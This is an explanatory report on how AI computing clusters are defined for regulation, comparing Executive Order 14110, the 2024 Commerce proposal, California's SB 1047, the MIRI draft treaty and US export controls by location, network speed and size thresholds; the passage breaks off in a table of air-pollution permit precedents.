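# Defining an AI computing cluster by location and network speed

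## Why a per-site threshold needs a definition of a cluster

An AI computing cluster is a group of specialised chips connected by fast cables and switches so that they can work together on one computation. Companies build clusters to train large AI models and run them for customers. Since 2023, governments and researchers have written or proposed rules that apply only to clusters above a certain size. Such a rule needs a size threshold and a way to decide which machines count towards it. Under Executive Order 14110 (2023), which stayed in force until January 2025, machines counted together if they shared one datacenter and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. That definition does not fit every large system. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), companies trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several datacenters.

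### Per-site and aggregate thresholds

A per-site threshold applies to each cluster or site separately, and in its lightest form it triggers a report. The executive order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and computing power to the US Department of Commerce. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the department said it wanted to know how many US companies were developing powerful general-purpose models, or had the hardware to do so, because the defence industry would come to depend on such models and adversaries might use them too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) describes the reporting duty as covering clusters that could be used for the largest training runs. The duty depended on the hardware's capacity, regardless of how its owner was using it.

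Registration asks more of an owner. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. It would forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. (The H100 is a widely used NVIDIA processor, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

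A per-site threshold also helps an inspector account for chips. If a developer declares its training runs, the inspector will want to compare the declaration with what the machines could have done over the same period. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that this works only if the inspector knows how the developer configured the cluster and which devices it included; otherwise the developer can report some of its training and conceal the rest. No government makes this comparison yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them relied on developers' self-reported figures.

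Unlike a per-site threshold, an aggregate threshold applies to the total that one owner or state holds, wherever the chips are. It would need a record like the registry Belfield (2025) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers log each transfer. Every state-of-the-art chip could also be given a unique digital identity. Suppose a company keeps 15 H100-equivalents at each of 100 addresses. No address passes a per-site threshold of 16, but the company's total of 1,500 exceeds an aggregate threshold of 1,000.

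The aggregate total doesn't depend on how the owner connects the chips, so calculating it requires no definition of a cluster. It does require a reliable record of who owns which chips, and it doesn't show whether the chips can work together. Two countries can have equal totals even if one has a few enormous datacenters and the other has thousands of small firms with one server each. A per-site threshold captures that difference, but only if the rule specifies where one cluster ends and the next begins.

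### Units of computing

These rules measure size in arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. FLOP counts the total operations done, as in a training run, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can do them. Counting operations requires a convention. The Commerce proposal counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the basic step in AI work, as two operations.

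A chip's speed also depends on precision, because it works faster on shorter numbers. An H100 can do 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the rate that defines one H100-equivalent, and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. To account for this, the MIRI draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

A single limit in H100-equivalents allows very different numbers of chips, depending on the chip model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that 50 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips come to 15.76 H100-equivalents, just under the MIRI limit. NVIDIA lists a site with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips at 160 exaFLOP/s (160 billion billion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. Each Rubin chip is therefore worth about four H100s, so four of them reach the limit.

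The total computation in a training run is the hardware's rate multiplied by time, so a limit on hardware restricts how much training can be done in a given period. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at their full 16-bit rate would take two years to do that much computation, or one year in 8-bit arithmetic. The true times would be longer because real hardware rarely reaches its theoretical rate. One site of that size is a minor concern on its own, but fifty working together are a greater concern because they could do the same computation in as little as a fiftieth of the time.

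Rahman calls such a site a node, meaning a self-contained group of chips in one place that is part of a larger network. How much the nodes can do together depends partly on bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second. Engineers quote bandwidth in bits (Gbit/s) or bytes (GB/s). One byte is eight bits, so figures from different data sheets can look closer or further apart than they are.

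### Why training makes chips exchange data

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how each parameter should change to improve the result, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. One chip would take far too long, so developers use data parallelism. Kryś and colleagues describe this as training several copies of the model at once, each on its own share of the data, and then synchronising them so that their parameters match again.

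The copies of the model use the bandwidth to synchronise. Each copy produces one correction for every parameter, and in the traditional method the copies combine their corrections after every step. For Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, a full set of corrections in 16-bit numbers takes up 810 gigabytes.

Chips must also exchange data because the model does not fit in one chip's memory. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Llama's parameters alone would fill more than ten of them. Developers therefore spread each copy of the model over a group of chips, which pass intermediate results to one another within every step. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, and the slowest link can hold up the whole group.

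Inference, running a finished model to answer requests, involves much less of this because the parameters no longer change and the copies have nothing to synchronise. A large model still needs a group of chips joined by fast links to hold it, but a company can put one such group in Ohio and another in Finland, send each customer to either, and never connect the two. The long-distance network carries mostly requests and answers.

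Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The model makes many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Much of the computing goes into making the attempts, which is inference, so separate sites can do it if they periodically receive updated parameters. Rahman treats pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, as the phase that needs the most communication, and considers reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites. Kryś and colleagues likewise judge the later stages of training well suited to scattered hardware, though the early evidence on quality is mixed. They say that INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on decentralised machines, seemed to perform worse than the model it started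 from, but they could not tell whether the decentralised method was the cause.

A network-speed test mostly identifies hardware that can pretrain models. A fleet of small servers that only answered questions could be connected by slow links and still do as much arithmetic as a training cluster. A test that required fast links throughout would exclude that fleet, however large it grew.

### Four tiers of connection

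The links between AI chips fall into four tiers. The figures below come from NVIDIA's specifications for the links inside a rack (a cabinet of servers), NVIDIA's description of its Rubin system, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, and Rahman, who quotes average internet speeds for April 2026. The last column shows how long one link would take to carry Llama's 810 gigabytes of corrections. A real cluster divides that load among many links, so these times are useful only for comparing the tiers.

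| Tier | What it joins | Typical speed | Time for 810 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside a rack | Up to 72 chips | 14,400 Gbit/s per chip (Blackwell generation), 28,800 Gbit/s (Rubin generation) (NVIDIA) | Under 1 second |
| Datacenter network | Racks at one site | Over 400 Gbit/s as standard (Rahman); 800 Gbit/s for Blackwell Ultra (StorageReview); 1,600 Gbit/s per Rubin chip (NVIDIA) | 4 to 16 seconds |
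| Dedicated fibre | Sites of one operator | No standard figure; capacity grows with the number of fibres in use and the equipment at each end | Varies |
| Public internet | Almost anything | US average 310 Mbit/s down and 57 up; China 207 down and 47 up (Rahman) | 32 to 38 hours to upload |

Rubin chips communicate 18 times as fast within a rack as over the datacenter network, or 9 times if the rack figure adds together traffic in both directions. The gap between the datacenter network and a household connection is far larger. A standard 400 Gbit/s datacenter link is about 7,000 times as fast as the average American upload speed, which matters because every node has to send its corrections as well as receive those of others.

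Almost any bandwidth threshold between 1 and 400 Gbit/s would separate an ordinary datacenter from an ordinary home, but dedicated fibre is harder to classify. Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could synchronise distant datacenters over "dark fibre", unused cable already in the ground across the United States. An operator that activates enough of it can give two distant sites a connection with as much bandwidth as many links within one building, although the signal still takes longer to arrive. Even household speeds are usable for some runs, because low-communication training lets copies of a model train separately for many steps between exchanges.

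### Why regulators watch clusters

Ansari gives the usual case for regulating computing power: it is detectable because training needs facilities that use a great deal of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to find or measure.

Large clusters have these properties to an unusual degree. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, where 100 megawatts is the consumption of around 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Rahman concludes that nobody can hide a datacenter that large, since satellite images show the buildings and the grid operator sees the load. Developers put the chips at one site because this gives every chip a fast connection to the others, lets a single staff maintain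 them all, and makes it easier to recover when a chip fails.

There are also few owners. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) accepts that such a high threshold would not capture every cluster capable of training a frontier model, but considers it useful because it would identify the firms that matter. That argument is fair for a reporting rule but weaker for a treaty, whose purpose is to find the parties that would rather stay unidentified.

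Sites quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design uses 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin chip, including cooling and other equipment, so a node at the MIRI limit would draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight of the households in Kryś and colleagues' comparison. Even for larger installations, electricity use is a coarse signal. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. He adds that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the method.

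### Two ways for a definition to fail

A definition of a cluster can miss machines that work together. If a company splits a cluster between two buildings and runs one training job across both, each building may fall below the threshold when counted separately. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, for example when a company runs out of grid power at one site and builds the second half elsewhere.

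A definition can also group together machines that do not work together. A commercial datacenter may rent servers to hundreds of unrelated customers over one shared network, and a definition based only on network connections would treat all those servers as a single cluster. The problem is worse if the definition includes machines that are transitively connected, meaning joined directly or through a chain of other machines, where every link meets the bandwidth test. If the required speed were 50 Mbit/s and there were no condition on location, much of the internet would count as one cluster.

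How much each error matters depends on what the rule does to the machines it covers. Under a reporting duty, grouping too many machines into one cluster creates extra paperwork, and the Commerce Department estimated the total burden of its proposal at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Under the MIRI draft, the same mistake could force a university or small business to move its chips into a monitored facility. Missing a cluster is tolerable in an industrial survey, which needs only a good picture of the sector. For Scher and colleagues, it could make the agreement fail, because they hold that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

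A lower threshold does not remove the problem, because a company determined to avoid the rule can divide its hardware again. This works until the pieces are too small or too poorly connected to train anything useful together. A lower threshold also brings in more small owners who work alone.

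## The 2023 executive order's test and later versions of it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(b)(ii) of the official text, published in the US government's daily journal, the Federal Register (2023), defined a reportable cluster. A cluster had to contain "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". The machines also had to have a "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second ...".

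The order's three tests applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions. The order instructed the secretary to do this after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep the conditions up to date.

### What owners and developers had to report

The order required individuals as well as companies to report a cluster's existence, location and computing power, but not its chip models or network. An official who received only the required details could not have checked whether the owner had applied the networking test correctly.

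The order separately required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They had to describe the training and the security around it, say who held the finished parameters, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. This duty did not depend on where the hardware was, so a developer that split its training between two datacenters might have had no cluster to report but would still have had to report the model. The cluster test therefore mattered most for owners who did not train large models themselves, such as cloud companies that rent out machines.

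The same three tests appear in section 4.2(c)(iii). The order directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the secretary decided which models those were, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met all three tests. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided the interim definition by dividing a training run of any size between two datacenters.

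### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The act bars publication of the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

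The bureau later wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful general-purpose models. It did not mention a separate survey of companies that owned a large cluster but trained no models on it.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any large training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The topics the draft regulation listed for the bureau's questions were all about models, covering their training, parameters, test results and safety. BIS could have asked about other matters, but the list did not include a cluster's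 location or network.

The proposal changed the definition of a cluster in three ways. It raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, dropped the condition that the machines be in a single datacenter, and specified that the 10^20 operations per second should be counted "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips part of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the faster rate this allows, which for NVIDIA's chips is usually double the ordinary one, but developers seldom train large models this way. Excluding sparsity prevents a cluster from crossing the threshold because of an advertised rate that its owner could rarely use.

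The higher speed threshold excludes more machines, although Rahman's figure of over 400 Gbit/s for a standard datacenter link suggests that most modern training clusters would still qualify. Dropping the location condition brings in machines at different sites if the connection between them is fast enough. BIS gave no reasons for either change, and its notice is inconsistent about the location condition. The request for comments refers to machines connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, while the draft regulation refers to "data center networking". The choice of wording could affect whether machines in two cities connected by a fast private cable qualify.

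President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but did not bar BIS from finishing it, because the bureau's power to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act. There is no public sign that BIS has issued a final rule since, and it is less clear whether the bureau formally withdrew the proposal.

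### California's bill

California's legislature passed its own definition in 2024 in Senate Bill 1047, which addressed the safety of the largest AI models. The bill's text, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), repeats the federal tests for network speed and computing rate almost word for word but has no single-datacenter condition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes the same definition, so California had left out the location test before Commerce proposed to do so.

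The bill used the definition to decide which operators had to check their customers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose. It also had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. An operator that failed to do this faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

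These checks depended on the size of the operator's cluster as well as on the customer's use of it. A customer could have avoided them by renting machines from three smaller providers, none of which operated a cluster above the threshold. The bill allowed courts to look past corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability, but this would not have applied to unrelated providers.

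Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) acknowledges that the bill covered providers of computing power as well as developers, but Newsom's main objections concerned the models rather than how to define a cluster. He argued that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting.

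### What is in force in late 2026

None of the definitions discussed so far is legally binding in October 2026, and the closest American successors measure something else. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, describes it as narrower than its predecessor and based on transparency. The summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists duties for developers of the largest models but none for cluster operators.

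President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up permits for data centers. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. The order has no network test. The incentive is also reversed, because passing the threshold helps a developer get permits faster, so there is no reason to split a project to stay below it.

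Other countries' laws or more specialised regulations may still define a cluster. US export controls, for example, have since 2022 defined a supercomputer by its computing rate within a maximum physical volume. The volume limit is a kind of location test, but the definition has no minimum network speed.

### The four definitions compared

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, is the most recent of the four texts. It would require owners to declare each "covered chip cluster" and open it to monitoring, and its definition of the term is much broader than the American ones.

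| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | SB 1047 (2024) | Commerce proposal (September 2024) | MIRI draft (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One datacenter | No condition | No condition | Co-location is enough |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers is enough |
| Joint use | No condition | No condition | No condition | Networking to run workloads together is enough |
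| Size | 10^20 operations per second | At least 10^20 | Over 10^20, without sparsity | Over 16 H100-equivalents |
| Consequence | Report to Commerce | Operator must check customers | Quarterly notices and answers to questions | Declaration, inspection and monitoring of use |
| Status in October 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Not final when the order ended | Proposal only |

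Scher and colleagues give examples of the hardware they mean to include: a GB200 NVL72, which is a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips; a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips; Huawei's CloudMatrix 384; three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building; and every supercomputer. Two of those H100 servers would not be covered, because they contain exactly 16 chips and the limit applies only above 16.

### "And" against "or"

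The executive order requires owners to report a cluster only if it meets all three tests, so an owner can avoid reporting by making it fail any one of them. The owner could put half the machines in another datacenter, or connect the two halves of one building at exactly 100 Gbit/s, because the order covers only faster connections. In either case, each half would count separately and might fall below the size threshold.

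The MIRI draft still requires a minimum size, but chips count as networked together if they meet any one of three tests: they are physically co-located, the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". Two groups of chips therefore count as separate only if they meet none of these tests.

The two approaches are hard to compare directly because their size limits are so different. Suppose every text used the same size limit, and a company had two groups of machines, each with 60 per cent of that limit. The company would have to report or register only if the two groups counted as one cluster. In the table, a fast link is one with more bandwidth than the text requires.

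| Arrangement of the two groups | Executive order: location and network | SB 1047 and Commerce: network only | MIRI: location, network or joint use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, fast link | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
| Same building, slow link | Separate | Separate | One cluster |
| Two sites, fast link | Separate | One cluster, if a link between sites counts as datacenter networking | One cluster |
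| Two sites, slow link, one shared job | Separate | Separate | One cluster |
| Two sites, slow link, unrelated jobs | Separate | Separate | Separate |

The fourth row matters most for low-communication training. Only the MIRI draft covers it, through its test of joint use, which has no minimum network speed. If 20 volunteers each contributed one H100 at home to a shared training run, their chips would form a covered cluster even over household internet connections.

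That test is also harder to apply than the others. An inspector can determine a server's location or a cable's speed by examining the equipment, but whether distant machines are working on the same job depends on what their owners are running, which the owners can change quickly. The executive order avoided this problem by considering only what the hardware could do.

Joining the tests with "or" also covers unrelated machines. If three companies each keep one eight-chip H100 server in the same commercial datacenter, a literal reading of the co-location test makes the 24 H100s a single covered cluster, even if no cable connects the servers and the companies have no relationship. The executive order raises the same disputes over what counts as one place and how to add up bandwidth for a networking test, but under "or" a broad answer to either question is enough to cover a small owner.

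A more basic problem is the draft's wording, which covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit. Taken literally, "any set" includes chips that don't share a building, a network or an owner, which would make the three tests unnecessary. Scher and colleagues clearly intend something narrower, because their notes describe the clusters as sets of interconnected chips, and Article V allows smaller groups to stay outside monitored facilities as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. A final treaty would need to remove the ambiguity, because a government accused of hiding a cluster would have a strong reason to argue over it.

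### How large the thresholds are

Dividing the executive order's 10^20 operations per second by the H100's 16-bit rate gives the number of chips:

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

At the doubled 8-bit rate, about 50,500 H100s would be enough. The order does not specify a precision. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the fastest format, while "for training AI" suggests one that developers train in, which could be either 16-bit or 8-bit because developers have used both. The order doesn't exclude sparsity either, so an owner who used the highest advertised 8-bit rate would reach the threshold with about 25,000 H100s.

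The choice of precision could decide whether a company had anything to report. Suppose a company had two separate datacenters with 60,000 H100s each. Each site could do about 0.59 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the threshold. Counted in 8-bit arithmetic, the same site could do 1.19 × 10^20 and would be reportable by itself. The Commerce proposal ruled out sparsity but also did not specify the precision.

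A cluster at the order's threshold, with its chips running at their theoretical maximum the whole time, would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to do the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. At 50 per cent of the maximum, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the run would take about 23 days. A cluster one-tenth the size, too small to report, could finish it in under eight months at the same efficiency.

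A fixed computing rate also takes fewer chips to reach as chips get faster. It takes 25,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips to reach 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and in NVIDIA's design they would draw about 63 megawatts. The 100 megawatts in the 2025 permitting order would power 40,000 of them, for a total of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The two thresholds now correspond to sites of a similar size, but the gap between them will grow if chips continue to do more arithmetic per watt.

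The executive order told Commerce to update the order's conditions. SB 1047 required a state agency to revise the thresholds for models every year from 2027, but gave it no such task for clusters, so the figure of 10^20 would have stayed in the statute until the legislature changed it.

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes to 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The executive order's threshold is about 6,300 times higher, or about 3,200 times higher if the order's figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster at the order's threshold could perform, in less than three hours, the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft prohibits in a single training run. Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to perform the order's 10^26 FLOP, even at their full 16-bit rate.

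The MIRI draft also deals with precision, through a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, its owner takes the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do each second, in trillions, doubles that number to count operations, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 does 495 trillion such steps in 16-bit arithmetic and 990 trillion in 8-bit, and both give the same result:

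2 × 495 × 16 = 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840

Halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, so its TPP stays the same. A cluster's size is the sum of its chips' TPP, and the limit is 253,440. The draft calls this sum "effective" computing capacity but doesn't reduce it for slow connections or for time that chips spend waiting, so 16 poorly connected H100s count as much as 16 in one rack.

### Why MIRI chose 16 chips

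Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s partly to fit their limits on training. They would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent efficiency, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without getting it, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

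The argument is weaker for a third limit in the same draft. The draft would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. At the same efficiency, 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. Anyone can already download many capable models, so an owner could start from one of them and exceed the limit without having enough chips to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues' reasons for choosing 16 don't address this case.

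They do not expect the hardware limit to be enough by itself. They think training on this scale probably poses minimal risk, provided the treaty also bans research into more efficient ways of building powerful AI. Without that ban, 16 chips could produce more capable models each year as methods improved.

They also wanted to exempt ordinary people. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and nobody would exceed the limit by keeping some old games consoles. The network speed of 25 Gbit/s has a similar purpose. It is faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so a home connection would not make someone's computer part of a cluster. This reasoning works for hobbyists, but less well for universities and small companies, which can own three servers without being near the frontier of AI.

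The last consideration is how small a cluster inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that datacenters with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They accept that a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, and say they chose it partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible.

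On that scale, the executive order's threshold of 50,500 or 101,000 H100s was in the easy range. Intelligence agencies could probably have found most of these sites without a report, although they would still have learned from it who owned the machines and how powerful the machines were. The MIRI limit is well within the difficult range, so enforcing it would depend much more on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. Under the draft, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case somebody builds a cluster from loose chips.

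Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could work down to the limit in stages, first declaring and centralising sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and so on. This would give inspectors time to improve their methods, but also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller sites.

The limit of 16 could also change. The treaty's definitions appear as *Article II* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A footnote there describes 16 as twice the number that the book called clearly safe, but probably safe for some time yet. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8. Under their draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless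 the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

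## The co-location test and systems that span several sites

The 2023 executive order counted machines together only if they shared a single datacenter, but it did not define a datacenter. That gap matters most to an owner close to the threshold. Suppose a company has 190,000 H100s and installs half of them at each of two sites. In 16-bit arithmetic, each site can do

95,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

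which is 6 per cent below the order's threshold of 10^20. The two sites together reach 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly double the threshold. With all the chips in one datacenter on a fast network, the company would have had to report a cluster. With the chips at two sites it would have had nothing to report, unless the Commerce Department counted in 8-bit arithmetic.

This leaves out a lot of hardware. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) identified xAI's Colossus as the most powerful AI supercomputer they knew of in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, only 5 per cent more than the company in the example had, and could reach 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

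### What can count as one site

The smallest candidate is a data hall, a single room of racks. A large datacenter has several halls, and its owner can run cables between them, so a rule based on halls would divide nearly every big cluster. A building is easier for an inspector to identify, but operators often put several buildings on one plot and connect them with short fibre cables. The company with 190,000 H100s could avoid a rule based on buildings by putting up two datacenters side by side.

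A campus rule would count those two buildings together, but it needs a boundary. Property lines aren't always a sensible choice, because a public road or a strip of someone else's land may run through a development.

Some operators spread their buildings over a metropolitan area. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart, around Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion, and another about 50 miles away. Google has been installing high-bandwidth fibre at sites in the region. Council Bluffs is in Iowa and the other two cities are in Nebraska, so neither state's regulator would have authority over the whole group. A circle wide enough to include all four sites could also include other companies' datacenters.

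The last candidate is one owner's share of a building. Commercial datacenters rent space to many tenants, who bring their own machines. If three tenants each keep 40,000 H100s in the same building, the building holds 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, above the executive order's threshold, but each tenant has only 4 × 10^19. Neither the tenants nor the landlord would have had a cluster to report, because no tenant possesses all the chips and the landlord possesses none. Counting by owner gives a sensible answer here, provided the rule treats a parent company and its subsidiaries as one owner. Otherwise a company could divide its chips among three subsidiaries and have them counted as three tenants.

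### Two definitions in use

For a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues defined an AI supercomputer as a computer system that can support the training of large AI models and stands on "a contiguous campus". They rejected a single building as the boundary because well-connected chips can span several buildings. They couldn't use a fixed distance, such as 2 or 5 miles, because they didn't know exactly where most of the systems were. Having no distance limit would have required details of each system's network, which owners almost never publish.

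The objections to a fixed distance and to having no limit are about what an outside researcher can find out. A government can require owners to report locations, as the executive order did, or link speeds, so it is freer to choose either approach.

The definition is less clear about networks. The main text sets no network condition, but in an appendix Pilz and colleagues describe the chips on a campus as "linked by high-bandwidth networks". They still include systems whose networks are too weak for efficient training, because an owner can usually upgrade the network for around 10 to 20 per cent of the system's total cost. In practice, therefore, they tested for location and size.

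Under their size test, a system qualifies if it has at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when it starts operating. When Colossus was the leading system, the threshold was about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 2,000 H100s. A relative threshold doesn't go out of date as chips improve, but it is awkward as the basis for a legal duty, because owners would have to know the size of a competitor's largest cluster to tell whether they had to report their own.

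Pilz and colleagues found it hard to apply the boundary they had chosen. They marked eight entries as probably spanning more than one campus and could not decide about another 20. Company announcements and Chinese systems were the hardest to check, and some Chinese sources give one total for a computing zone that contains several separate campuses. The dataset also doesn't record whether a developer used two supercomputers for the same training run, so the two sites with 95,000 H100s each would appear in it as unrelated systems.

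US export controls use a much smaller boundary. Exporters need a licence for many goods if they know that the goods will go into a supercomputer in China or certain other countries. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet or less. That is the volume of 400 racks of the size BIS gives as an example, which would cover 6,400 square feet of floor to a height of 6.5 feet. The envelope can include the empty space between racks and adjacent floors of a building, so a system spread across several rows or floors can still count as one supercomputer if all of it fits.

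Spreading the chips out within a building would rarely get an AI cluster below this limit. NVIDIA rates an H100 at up to 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. That works out to fewer than four chips per rack, while a single standard server holds eight. An owner would have to spread 95,000 H100s evenly over more than nine acres of floor to keep them below that density.

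Dividing the chips between sites would not help a large operator avoid the rule either. Each half of the 190,000 H100s would have more than 60 times the computing power needed to qualify as a supercomputer. The rule avoids the two-site problem by setting a low computing limit as well as a small volume. This suits export control, where officials need to know only whether a chip is going into some machine above the limit. They could not use the rule to determine how large the whole cluster was or whether two supercomputers were working together.

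BIS doesn't specify the envelope's shape, so 41,600 cubic feet could also be a strip one foot wide, 6.5 feet high and more than a mile long, though presumably nobody intends that reading. The 64-bit and 32-bit rates suit scientific computing better than AI, which mostly uses shorter numbers. But BIS defines a system as items that "operate together to perform a function", so unrelated servers in the same room should not count together as a supercomputer. The MIRI draft's co-location test has no such condition.

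### A precedent in air-pollution permits

American regulators have long had to decide when two industrial sites count as one. Under the Clean Air Act, a "major source" of pollution needs an operating permit, and a source generally becomes major at 100 tons of a pollutant a year. An owner with two plants that emit 60 tons each therefore has the same incentive to have them counted separately as the owner of two half-sized clusters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts facilities as one source only if they are under common control, belong to the same industry, and stand on "contiguous or adjacent properties". As under the executive order, facilities that fail any one of these tests are counted separately.

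The EPA has rarely had trouble with the word "contiguous", which describes properties that touch each other, but "adjacent" was harder to interpret. For decades the agency often treated facilities as adjacent because they worked together, even when they were many miles apart. The table lists some of the decisions that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012).

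| Facilities | Distance apart | Connection | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bulk gas terminals (1999) | 0.9 miles | None | Separate |
| Two General Motors plants (1981) | 1 mile | Railway | One source |
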